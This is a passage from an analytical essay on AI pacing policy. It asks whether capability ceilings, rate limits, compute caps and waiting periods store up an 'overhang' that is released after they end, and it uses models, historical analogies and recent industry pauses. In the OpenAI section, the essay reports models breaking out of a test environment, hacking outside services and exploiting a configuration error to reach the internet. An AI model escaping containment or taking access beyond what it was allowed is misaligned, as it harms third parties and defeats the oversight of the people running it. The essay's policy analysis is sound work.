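| Compute stands still during the pause | Month 30 | 12 |
| Compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of fourfold | Month 24.7 | 6.7 |
| Research speed is proportional to compute | Month 20.8 | 2.8 |
| The pause starts in month 10 | Month 26.5 | 8.5 |
| The pause lasts 24 months | Month 30.5 | 12.5 |
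| Research continues behind a ceiling | Month 19.2 | 1.2 |

All the catch-up in Gan's pause comes from growing compute. If compute doesn't grow during the pause, the company resumes its old path afterward. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for worldwide sales of AI chips, capability rises only slightly more slowly after the pause than with Gan's fourfold growth. How much research speeds up with more compute matters more. If doubling the compute doubled the speed of research, the company would regain more than nine of the 12 months.

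A pause that starts in month 10 leaves a longer delay, because the company has less of the climb left in which to make up time. The rest of the climb still takes only 4.5 months instead of eight. After a 24-month pause, the whole climb takes 6.5 months, and growth is on average nearly three times as fast as it would have been without the pause. So a longer pause delays the end of the climb more and makes the rise steeper.

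The last row matters most for capability ceilings, because a ceiling need not stop research as Gan's pause does. If research continues at full strength behind the ceiling, helped only by AI at the permitted level, φ stays at its starting value. By month 12, the feasible frontier reaches 0.21, not far short of the 0.29 the company would have reached without the ceiling. If the company could immediately build a model at that level, the takeoff period would end only 1.2 months later than without the ceiling.

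That is close to a jump, but it ignores the bottlenecks. If the company needed three months to build the first stronger model, and had only the old one to help with research until then, the end would come in month 20.2. If building took no time but half of the stored progress failed at full scale, it would come in month 21.1. All these dates are earlier than Gan's 23.2. Capability would therefore probably rise faster after a ceiling that leaves research alone than after a pause that stops it, unless most of the stored methods fail or the missing intermediate models matter a great deal.

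A reader of the AI Impacts essay suggested another reason to expect capability to rise sharply after a ceiling is lifted. Companies that cannot get more compute may look harder for efficient methods, and some of those methods would also work with a lot of compute. AI Impacts is sceptical because it is hard to explain why companies would have neglected such gains before.

A company could also choose not to catch up, since nothing technical forces it to. Gan calculates that after a year in which compute has quadrupled, a company could follow its original path exactly 12 months late while using an eighth of its compute for capability research instead of half. Competition makes companies unlikely to hold back like this without a rule.

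### Anthropic's six-week delay

One small real case is the delay that Amodei (2026) announced in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

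*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports the AI Futures Project's estimate that the 42-day delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect.

Anthropic could regain those days later through catch-up growth, or it might not lose them at all. As Lifland describes it, the delay does not stop research and development. Anthropic's researchers can keep running experiments with the models they have, so the training run that starts in January can use a better recipe than a November run would have. The main loss is that help from the next model arrives six weeks later.

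Gan's equation gives a rough split between the effects of catch-up and continued research. If a company stopped *all* capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period, the period would end about 15 days late, so growing compute would make up 27 of the 42 days. Even if catch-up accounts for all 27, continued research is needed to explain why Lifland's estimate is two or three days and not 15, which is about a third of the difference between 42 days and his estimate. Continued research probably explains most of the 27 days as well, because Anthropic doesn't have to make up progress it never lost. The split is rough because Lifland's estimate comes from a different model and Anthropic's delay may fall before the takeoff period begins.

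People who see only Anthropic's finished models may get a different impression, because the gap between two models would be longer than usual and the next step up would be larger, even if research continued steadily. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) prefers delaying the use of new models to delaying the training of their successors, partly because delaying training "results in an algorithmic overhang".

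It is unclear how much research Anthropic is continuing during the pause. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Archimedes wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend the time and compute on post-training, as part of its normal cycle. In that case, the pause might set progress back by less than two days. Another commenter, RogerDearnaley, pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capability work to safety, which would slow research itself and lengthen the delay. Six weeks is also too short for a company to miss a whole generation of models, so the pause is weak evidence about what happens after a ceiling that has lasted for years is lifted.

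Measures that interfere with research have larger effects in the same group's modelling. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research throughout the takeoff period, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that even these delays are short because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Larsen and Dean estimate that their 15 percent limit on compute for capability work would delay an explosive rise in AI capability by about a year.

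## Has a lifted restriction caused a sudden jump in other technologies?

Nobody has imposed a ceiling on AI and then lifted it, so all estimates of catch-up growth come from modeling. Other technologies provide historical cases, because wars, treaties and laws held several of them back for years while the engines, materials or factories they depended on kept improving.

### A search through several hundred graphs

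In a December 2023 study for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for precedents. He imagined a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities, followed by complete repeal. He defined the overhang as the gap between what AI can do under the ban and what it could do if the ban had never existed or had just ended. These two gaps differ if developers cannot return to the old trend at once.

Heninger took his cases from a database of 135 records of technologies' costs and output and from 21 AI Impacts case studies of sudden progress, which together gave him several hundred graphs. He searched these for a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the trend. He counted a match only if something outside the technology had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the growth afterwards. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later fully legalised.

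Only the land speed record showed faster growth after an externally caused pause. Record-breaking stopped in 1939 because the Second World War drew industry to other work. Engines kept improving, and the jet engine arrived, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds rose very quickly for two years. They never quite reached the 1920–1940 trend, and then progress paused again.

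Heninger discounts this case partly because so few people were trying. The most expensive cars cost tens of millions of dollars at most, and a better-funded field might have fitted a jet engine sooner, making progress more gradual. That reasoning doesn't apply well to a ceiling on AI. AI companies are rich, but a ceiling would bar them from using their better inputs early, so their money could only speed up progress after the ceiling lifts.

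Some other technologies advanced in bursts for engineering reasons, not because a restriction was lifted. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then quickly returned to trend. It stalled because the next generation needed three changes to work together, while most earlier generations had needed only one. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as new designs replaced ones that had reached their limits. For alcohol, which the United States banned from 1920 to 1933, Heninger found no usable price data. Americans drank less after the ban than before it, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

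He also uses nuclear power to test what people expect. The cost of building American reactors fell steeply in the mid-1960s, until tighter safety rules helped reverse the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope costs will fall tenfold. If the gains from the old trend had kept accumulating while the rules were in force, they should expect a fall of about a millionfold.

Heninger concludes that after a ban, AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate than leap ahead. He suggests three reasons. First, governments seldom lift restrictions completely. For example, after biologists agreed in 1974 to suspend experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, strict guidelines replaced the moratorium. Second, investors and skilled people leave a banned field and may not come back. Third, the field's suppliers lose a customer.

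Only a handful of the technologies in the search went through a pause imposed from outside, so only their graphs could show what happens after one. The search therefore supports a weaker conclusion than it would if all the graphs were relevant.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Heninger's readers proposed another candidate. In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies. The treaty (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922) allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each of capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. Japan got 315,000 tons, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns of more than 16 inches. Aircraft carriers were normally limited to 27,000 tons each, and the United States and Britain could each have 135,000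 tons of them in total. Cruisers and smaller warships could not exceed 10,000 tons each, but countries could build as many as they liked.

With a few exceptions, the signatories also stopped building capital ships for ten years. A 1930 treaty extended this "battleship holiday" by five years and limited cruisers too, according to *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an article on the naval history site Naval Gazing.

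Navies built up to the limits. Cruisers of 10,000 tons, the most the rules allowed, soon became standard, as an earlier Naval Gazing article (2018) notes. Japan, Italy and Germany cheated, for instance by building "10,000-ton" ships that weighed about 12,000 tons. Designers also got more performance out of each legal ton. The American battleship *Maryland*, finished in 1921, weighed 32,600 tons, carried eight 16-inch guns and could make 21 knots. The *Massachusetts*, designed to the 35,000-ton limit and finished in 1942, carried nine 16-inch guns and could make about 27 knots.

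The treaty was closer to a compute cap than to a capability ceiling, because it limited tonnage, an input, and allowed fighting power to rise. Navies used better engines and guns as they replaced or refitted their ships, whereas a capability ceiling would have made them hold those improvements back. Less unused potential could build up as a result, so the absence of a jump after the treaty ended would be only mild evidence against the overhang argument.

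The limits ended in stages. Japan walked out of the next round of talks, and the caps on total tonnage lapsed at the end of 1936. The remaining powers kept the 35,000-ton limit for each ship, with escalator clauses that let them exceed it if a country outside the agreement did. They raised the limit to 45,000 tons in 1938. By then Japan, which was free of any limit, had already started building the *Yamato*.

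| Battleship or battlecruiser | Entered service | Approximate tons |
|---|---|---|
| *Delaware* (US) | 1910 | 20,000 |
| *Hood* (Britain) | 1920 | 41,200 |
| *Maryland* (US) | 1921 | 32,600 |
| *Yamato* (Japan) | 1941 | 64,000 |
| *Massachusetts* (US) | 1942 | 35,000 |
| *Iowa* (US) | 1943 | 45,000 |

Battleship size did not catch up with the old trend. American battleships grew by a factor of 1.63 in the 11 years from the *Delaware* to the *Maryland*. Another 22 years at that pace would have produced ships of about 87,000 tons by 1943, nearly twice the size of the *Iowa*, though the limits of docks and canals would probably have prevented such growth anyway. The United States already had battleships of about 43,000 tons under construction when it signed the treaty, so the *Iowa* was roughly the size designers had reached two decades earlier. The *Yamato* is the best candidate for a jump,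 but it was only about 55 percent heavier than the *Hood*, which came 21 years earlier.

The number of ships did rise sharply. Britain began building two battleships on 1 January 1937, the first day it legally could, and three more later that year. This was partly a backlog, since existing fleets were nearing 20 years old, the usual age for replacement. The first of the new ships entered service in late 1940, nearly four years after work on it began.

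Heninger's readers argued most strongly for the example of American aircraft carriers. By one reader's count, the United States had seven fleet carriers and one small escort carrier at the start of the war and added 141 carriers during it, most of them small. If an escort carrier counts as 0.3 of a fleet carrier, the country built about eight times its pre-war force during the war. Each carrier was also more effective, because naval aircraft had improved greatly while the treaty capped carriers.

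The timing suggests that the war, rather than the end of the tonnage caps, caused the jump in American carrier building. Pent-up demand from the treaty years would have shown up in 1937, but the United States started only one fleet carrier between the end of the caps and the end of 1940. Congress approved a vast expansion in July 1940, after the fall of France, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Heninger later looked at total tonnage figures for many navies and saw something like an overhang in the American data and perhaps the Italian, but not in any other great power's. He came to distrust the figures, which mix warships with supply vessels and are in places wrong by a factor of ten.

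Nobody knows how large the fleets would have been without the treaty, so the size of the overhang is uncertain. Naval Gazing argues that they probably would not have been much larger, because the American and British governments would not have tolerated another arms race. StrategyPage's *An Overlooked Angle on the Naval Arms Limitation Treaties* argues that there would have been a ruinous three-way arms race by the mid-1920s, with Japan running out of money first. On either view, wartime demand explains most of the later building, and replacing old battleships explains some of the rest.

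### Why AI may not follow the pattern

A reader of Heninger's study on the AI Impacts blog suggested why other technologies might be poor guides to AI. In most fields, progress comes from research on the restricted technology itself. If nobody builds reactors, nobody learns to build them cheaply, and skilled workers and suppliers leave the industry. AI may depend more on computing power, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone trains a frontier model.

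The land speed record fits this reply well. Racing cars account for almost none of the demand for jet engines, so a halt in racing could not slow their development. AI chips are different because AI now drives the demand for advanced chips, so they no longer improve mainly for other reasons. Heninger pointed out in 2023 that AI was already a major market for graphics chips and the only market for some specialised ones.

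The reply still holds for a short ceiling, because the supply of computing power would probably keep growing through it, even if a long ceiling weakened investment. But it covers only the compute overhang. Training methods look more like reactor design, because developers can learn some of these methods only by building the models that the ceiling forbids.

### Modern chess programs on old computers

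Chess provides a direct measure of unused potential. In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue, which had 480 special-purpose chess chips, beat world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the forum writer hippke asked how much of that hardware a better program would have needed.

The test used Stockfish 8, a strong conventional chess program from 2016. To imitate slower computers, hippke limited the number of positions the program could examine and had it play 10,000 games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. From the results, hippke estimated the program's rating at each amount of computation, then matched those amounts to the speeds of old processors. Stockfish reached Kasparov's rating of 2,850 at the speed of an ordinary desktop computer from 1994. The gap between the old and new programs was equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress,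 or two to three orders of magnitude of computation.

A year later, hippke repeated the exercise in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using Stockfish's measured speed on old machines instead of general speed ratings. By this estimate, Stockfish could have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer from 1997, while the home programs of the time did not reach it until about 2006, so the gap was still nearly ten years. The gap narrows on very slow machines, where even a good program can examine too few positions. Stockfish lost 325 rating points when its computation was cut 128-fold from the highest level tested, and more than another 1,000 when it was cut a further 32-fold.

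The computers of the 1990s could have played far better chess than they did, but programmers didn't yet know how to write the software. No law was holding them back. They found improvements one at a time and released them as they went. The best home programs got stronger fairly steadily from 1984 onward, with no sudden jump despite a large overhang that lasted for years.

Under a ceiling, developers might accumulate finished methods that they could release together. The chess experiment cannot show how many methods developers would find if they were not allowed to test at full strength, or how long combining those methods would take. It also measures the computation needed to *run* a finished program, not how quickly developers could train a new one, which is the harder question for a ceiling on AI.

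### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

The closest events in AI are two halts at OpenAI. In July 2026, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and, according to Fortune (2026), four other services. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning (the stage of post-training that rewards successful answers) for two weeks on its newest models meant for release. The largest planned training run stayed on hold longer, while smaller runs continued.

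In September a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the company expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. Training resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

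Two weeks is too short to build up a detectable overhang. If chips grow 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, feasible effective compute rises by about 9 percent in two weeks, or 0.04 orders of magnitude. Catching up fully would bring the next model forward by at most two weeks, well within the normal variation in release dates.

The halts also changed how OpenAI works. It tightened the isolation of its research systems, barred internet access, and extended monitoring that uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the model use it checks. These measures could explain slower progress afterwards, while research that continued during the halts could explain faster progress. The halts did not apply to OpenAI's competitors, who could keep advancing the industry's frontier throughout.

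### What a handful of cases can show

Suppose that the land speed record, Prohibition, the DNA moratorium and the naval treaty were four fair tests, and that none produced a jump. That would happen about 6 percent of the time if jumps followed half of all lifted restrictions, and 32 percent of the time if they followed a quarter. These cases therefore count against the claim that a jump is nearly certain, but they are consistent with a one-in-four chance. If the land speed record counts as a jump, which is a reasonable reading, they are consistent even with a one-in-two chance, because four tests would produce no more than one jump 31 percent of the time.

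These odds are also based on treating AI as a typical technology. But the first stronger model after a ceiling is lifted could speed up work on its successor, whereas a faster car cannot help design the next one.

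## Does a rate limit prevent the overhang or only defer it?

A rate limit may not solve the overhang problem, because letting capability rise more slowly can also leave potential unused. It is an obvious alternative to a ceiling if the danger of a ceiling is the jump at the end. Amodei argued for slower progress in September 2026, writing that progress "will still seem fast", and in November he called a halt to AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

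### Two growth rates

Let the feasible frontier rise by *g* orders of magnitude a year and the permitted frontier by *r*. If the two start level, then after *t* years

overhang = (*g* − *r*) × *t*

Under a ceiling, *r* is zero, so the overhang is *gt*. If *g* is 1, the overhang reaches two orders of magnitude after two years under a ceiling and after four years under a rate limit with *r* = 0.5. A *g* of 1 is close to the present trend, because yearly growth of 2.5-fold in chips and 3.5-fold in algorithmic efficiency adds up to 0.94 orders of magnitude.

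By this measure the rate limit looks twice as good, but it has also bought less time. After four years, the best legal model stands two orders of magnitude above the starting point. Without any rule, developers would have got there in year two, so the rate limit has delayed them by two years. A two-year ceiling delays them by two years as well. In general, the delay under a rate limit is *t* − *rt*/*g*, and multiplying this by *g* gives (*g* − *r*)*t*, which is the overhang. So under either rule

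overhang = *g* × delay

As long as *g* is the same under both, a year of delay costs one order of magnitude of overhang, whichever rule buys it.

The gap shrinks only if *g* falls below *r*. If *g* drops from 1 to 0.25 after year four while the rate limit stays at 0.5, the gap closes by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year and takes eight more years to disappear.

| Orders of magnitude above the start | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 8 | Year 12 |
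|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible frontier | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Permitted frontier, rate limit | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Overhang, rate limit | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Overhang, ceiling | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

A slowdown in *g* can therefore eliminate the overhang under a rate limit, but under a ceiling it only makes the overhang grow more slowly.

The forum writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that a pause would cause such a slowdown by ending the investment boom and leaving only Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and denser chips. Chip performance per dollar grows about 1.3-fold a year, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. If algorithms added about as much again, *g* would be close to 0.25. Under a rate limit, unlike a pause, companies would have better models to sell every year, so investors would have less reason to leave.

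For some rate limits, a milder slowdown would be enough to prevent most of the overhang. In the earlier case where chip sales and experiments stopped growing, the feasible frontier rose by about half an order of magnitude a year, so a limit of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would have added almost nothing to the overhang.

### The case for letting capability rise

A rate limit close to the trend builds up very little overhang. With *g* = 1 and *r* = 0.9, the overhang takes ten years to reach an order of magnitude. Such a limit would delay AI by only about a month per year, so its main use would be to stop progress from speeding up further.

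A better argument for rate limits is that they give people experience with models as they improve. A two-year ceiling and a four-year rate limit could each have two orders of magnitude stored behind them, so the possible jump would be equally large if both failed. But safety researchers under the ceiling would have spent two years studying models of one strength, while those under the rate limit would have spent four years with progressively stronger ones, found out which of their methods stopped working, and seen what people do with the models. The jump under the rate limit would therefore start from a level that people had already learned to handle.

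Society gets the same chance to adjust. Leicht describes pacing as "flattening the curve", and points out that legislating is hard when a new generation of models arrives before a bill can pass. Leicht also thinks slower progress makes a drastic crackdown on the industry less likely, because politicians are most likely to impose one after AI has outpaced them. And because customers keep getting better products, fewer of them have a reason to want the rule repealed.

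Companies also have less reason to stockpile chips under a rate limit, because there is no single date when the restriction lifts. The limit allows only a small increase in capability each year, so a stockpile would bring little profit if nobody expects the limit to end.

### A theorem about speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) offers a formal counterpart to some of this argument. It models a company that scales up a technology and a regulator who does not know whether the technology will turn out good or bad. Both learn by doing, as the technology grows, and by waiting, as time passes at a given scale. Growth is irreversible. The company may know more than the regulator, and it is more willing to gamble than society is, either because it captures a larger share of the gains or because others bear much of the harm.

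The regulator first works out the path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, using only its own information and revising the path as news arrives. It then forbids the company to go above that path and leaves it alone below. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy has a better worst case across everything the company might know and every risk-loving preference it might have. Anything that makes a risk-loving company hold back would make society at least as cautious, so the company's restraint never leaves society worse off than the regulator's own path would. They also prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only policy with that guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

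These results are less relevant to the overhang than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines a speed limit as a sequence of caps on the *level* of the technology, one for each period, which may rise or stay the same. A cap that stays fixed for three years and then jumps counts as a speed limit, provided the regulator's information justifies it. The definition fits Pachocki's series of ceilings about as well as it fits a steady rate limit. A company that has fallen below the cap may also jump straight to it.

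In this model, nothing accumulates behind the cap, and the company can never break it. The theorems are therefore a good argument for adjusting a limit as evidence comes in, but they don't show that rate limits are better than ceilings or what happens when a limit fails.

### How the limit ends

A rate limit can end in a jump, and a ceiling doesn't have to. If a government repeals either the two-year ceiling or the four-year rate limit overnight, developers can start drawing on two orders of magnitude at once.

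Suppose instead that the government replaces the ceiling with a rate limit of 1.5 orders of magnitude a year, while *g* stays at 1. The gap then closes over four years. Raising the existing rate limit from 0.5 to 1.5 would also close its gap over four years. Either way, capability catches up by rising faster than the old trend, but at a pace everyone knows in advance. If the new limit were exactly 1, the gap would stay at two orders of magnitude for as long as the limit held.

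Larsen and colleagues defend the perplexity limit partly on the grounds that the stored potential may never produce a sudden jump, because the restrictions could last or governments could lift them only gradually.

In practice, a rate limit may be easier to end gradually than a ceiling. A regulator that runs a rate limit has to measure capability and approve new levels repeatedly, so it already has the staff and tests to raise the pace in stages. After a long ceiling, it might have to hire the staff and develop the tests from scratch. But this is an advantage only if the regulator controls how the rule ends. A court ruling, a change of government or a rival's breakthrough could end either rule in a day.

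### Stronger AI researchers

The comparison so far has used the same *g* for both rules. This unduly favors the rate limit, because companies use their own models for research. Under a ceiling, they can run more copies of these models but can't make them more capable, while a rate limit allows more capable ones every year. The feasible frontier may therefore rise faster under a rate limit.

How much AI speeds up research is disputed. Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026) starts from METR's estimate that AI is responsible for 80 percent of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips for their experiments. When Tadepalli counts that extra compute separately, AI's share falls below half.

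A simple model, which is an inference for the sake of comparison and not a published result, can show when the effect would matter. Let *P* be the permitted frontier in orders of magnitude above the start, and suppose that each order of magnitude adds *b* to the yearly growth of the feasible frontier:

*g* = *g*₀ + *b* × *P*

1. Under a ceiling *P* stays at zero, so the overhang after *t* years is *g*₀*t*, as before.
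2. Under a rate limit *P* = *rt*. Its average over the period is *rt*/2, so the feasible frontier reaches *g*₀*t* + *brt*²/2.
3. Subtracting the permitted frontier leaves an overhang of (*g*₀ − *r*)*t* + *brt*²/2.
4. This is larger than *g*₀*t* once *bt*/2 is greater than 1, which happens after 2/*b* years.

The answer does not depend on the pace *r*, because a faster limit releases more capability but also brings in stronger researchers sooner, and the two effects grow in proportion to each other. With *g*₀ = 1, *r* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.5, the rate limit overtakes the ceiling after four years.

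| Overhang (orders of magnitude) | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Rate limit, no feedback | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Rate limit, *b* = 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | 7.5 |

Setting *b* to 0.5 assumes that AI researchers one order of magnitude stronger would nearly double the pace of algorithmic progress, which is now about 0.54 orders of magnitude a year. Tadepalli uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, nearly doubling the pace with the same chips takes a workforce about 3.3 times as productive. This seems possible, since ten times the effective compute makes the tasks a model can finish about 2.8 times as long, though longer tasks are not the same as more productive research. If *b* were only 0.25, the rate limit would store less than the ceiling for eight years.

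Several things could change the answer. If experiments are the bottleneck, better researchers will mostly wait for results, and *b* will be small. But a company with better models to sell can afford more chips, which raises *g* under a rate limit even if its AI researchers add nothing. The method also becomes unreliable as the numbers grow, and developers have no experience with anything close to an overhang of seven orders of magnitude.

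The rate limit probably stores less overhang if it lasts a year or two, but it may well store more if it lasts most of a decade, unless it also covers the models that do the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes one way to cover them, a "freeze", which sets a capability level above which companies may not use a model for AI research. Under a freeze, *P* in the equation above stops rising, even if the models that customers use keep improving.

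With feedback, a limit also prevents some progress instead of only deferring it. With *b* = 0.5 and no rule, capability would rise by 3.4 orders of magnitude in two years, because each advance would speed up the next. Under the ceiling, companies store 2 of those orders of magnitude and do not produce the other 1.4, because they lack the AI researchers to do so. Under the rate limit, they release 1, store 1.5 and do not produce the remaining 0.9. The ceiling therefore prevents more progress, though that progress could come quickly after a repeal.

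### Moving compute out of capability research

Larsen and Dean's limit on compute for capability research depends on disclosure. Each company would log the jobs run on its chips, sort them by whether they help make models more capable, and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In one of their examples, capability research falls from 64 to 19 percent of a company's compute. The share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the share for safety and other research that doesn't advance capability from 4 to 11 percent.

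These chips are a compute overhang even though they are all in use, because a company can reassign them far more quickly than it can build a new data centre.

In Gan's scenario, research speed rises with the square root of research compute. Cutting capability research from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute delays the end of the takeoff period from month 18 to month 30. The cut slows research by a factor of √(50 ÷ 7.7), or about 2.5, so a company that went back to 50 percent would speed up its research about 2.5-fold at once. For Larsen and Dean's change from 64 to 19 percent, the same calculation gives a factor of 1.8.

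Gan does not work out what happens if the rule ends early, but the equation is enough to calculate it. The table again uses Gan's capability scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule ends in | Capability at that point | Months to the end of the takeoff period | Months for the same climb with no rule | Takeoff period ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | 0.09 | 9.4 | 12.3 | Month 21.4 |
| Month 18 | 0.19 | 5.7 | 8.6 | Month 23.7 |
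| Month 24 | 0.38 | 2.6 | 4.5 | Month 26.6 |
| Never | – | – | – | Month 30 |

The later the rule is repealed, the faster capability rises afterward. If it is repealed at month 24, the company has 3.4 times the compute that an unregulated company would have had at the same capability, and it covers the remaining three fifths of the scale in under three months. In this case, repeal causes a rapid jump even though the rule never stopped progress. The rule still leaves a lasting delay of 8.6 months, compared with 12 months if it had run to the end.

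Having to take chips away from paying customers might slow the company's return to research, but not for long. Compute doubles every six months in Gan's scenario, so a company that sent every new chip to capability research would have more than half its compute there within six months, without taking any from customers.

A fixed share of compute is also a poor substitute for a rate limit. Lifland and colleagues point out that most of the delay it creates comes at fairly low levels of capability, although they care most about slowing down later. In Gan's scenario, about 11 of the 12 extra months fall in the lower half of the capability scale. The company still crosses the upper half in 3.8 months, compared with 2.9 months at full speed.

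With a strict rate limit of just under 4 percent of the scale a month, the takeoff period would again end in month 30, but the time would be divided very differently. For most of the first 11 months the limit would change nothing, since progress would already be slower than the limit. But the company would then need 12.7 months for the upper half of the scale.

This is a much better use of the same delay, if time is most valuable when models are strongest. But that is also when repealing the limit would speed up progress the most. Suppose the company does only as much capability research as it needs to keep up with the limit. Halfway up the scale, repeal would make its progress 2.7 times as fast. Nine tenths of the way up, AI would be so good at research that the company would need only about 0.3 percent of its compute to stay at the limit, and repeal would make progress 12 times as fast.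 A company that kept researching at full strength would also have a stock of finished methods.

### Amodei's waiting period

In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei's proposed wait before a new model may do AI research starts at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially, so it is neither a ceiling nor a strict rate limit. Amodei compares the rule to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows a loop that feeds on itself. Anthropic's own 14-day wait could also grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

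A waiting period limits how often AI can take a step in improving AI, but not how large each step is. It could even encourage larger steps. A company that builds four models, each a quarter of an order of magnitude better than the last, has to wait four times, but it would wait only once if it saved up those improvements for one model that is a full order of magnitude better. Companies have other reasons to release models often, so a 14-day wait probably wouldn't change how often they do, but a wait of many months might.

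The delay is modest. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027 and covering even small improvements, would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months and the end of the takeoff period by 3.5 to 5 months. Gould and Bostock find that a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and they conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for.

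Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher about the 14-day wait, likening it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. If dangerous AI is six generations away, as Häggström supposes, six 14-day waits would add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate for the 14-day wait is 37 days, less than half that.

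In return, the wait creates only a small overhang, made up of models that exist but aren't yet allowed to do research. Each model leaves the overhang when its wait ends. With *g* = 1, a 60-day wait holds back about 0.16 orders of magnitude and a 90-day wait about 0.25. If *g* stays constant, so does the overhang, which isn't true of any other rule considered here. It grows only if progress speeds up.

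Progress speeds up during a takeoff period. Two months into Gan's full-speed path, the newest model does research only about 6 percent faster than the model from two months earlier. By the end of the period, it does research 2.5 times as fast as the model from two months earlier. Ending a two-month wait could therefore speed up research by a factor of roughly 2.5 at most, and probably somewhat less, since the wait would have slowed progress. The company would see the speedup immediately, because the better model would already be running on its servers.

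A longer wait delays AI more and also stores up a larger overhang. Lifland and colleagues suggest a wait of nine months. In Gan's scenario, companies would have to do their research with models from 21 months earlier to delay AI by a full year.

### Almost every brake stores something

Larsen and colleagues concluded in December 2026 that almost all proposals for slowing AI down create some kind of overhang. The proposals differ in what they allow to build up.

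| Proposal | What builds up | What a company can do on the day the rule ends |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on pretraining perplexity | Training methods that researchers have found but may not use at full scale | Start a larger and better training run |
| Smaller share of compute for capability research | Chips doing other work | Move the chips back to research |
| Wait before using new models for research | Models stronger than the ones doing the research | Put the newest model to work |

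Progress stored up under the perplexity limit takes the longest to appear once the limit is lifted, because someone still has to train the model. But Larsen and colleagues warn that rivals could steal unused methods or employees could leak them, which could let other developers speed up while the limit is still in force. Chips are much harder to steal. Larsen and colleagues also say that Pachocki's version would store slightly less progress than a cap on all general capabilities, because it leaves post-training unrestricted.

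Even a complete pause would not stop all progress. In the version Lifland and colleagues describe, companies must use all their compute to serve customers, which makes frontier training impossible. They note that companies could generate training data before the pause and save it for later, and that human engineers would keep finding ways to run models more cheaply.

In the AI Futures Project's modelling, a rule that makes companies do research with nine-month-old models gives faster progress at low levels of capability, and slower progress at high ones, than minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. The rule has more effect if AI improves itself quickly, so people who doubt this will happen have less reason to object to it. elifland and romeo think a cap on research compute is about as good as a wait or a freeze, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The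 cap would slow companies at once, and the restriction on research models would do more in the long run.

A company under both rules would have both kinds of reserve: spare chips and a better model to run on them. Halfway up the scale in Gan's scenario, going back to the old share of compute would speed up research 2.5-fold. Ending a two-month wait at the same time would multiply that by roughly 1.3, for a total speedup of about 3.3-fold.

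## Does a growing overhang make a limit more likely to be broken?

Governments do not always choose when a limit ends. A company may break it, a treaty may collapse, or somebody may leak the methods that companies are holding back. A growing overhang could make each of these more likely.

### What a breach gains and costs

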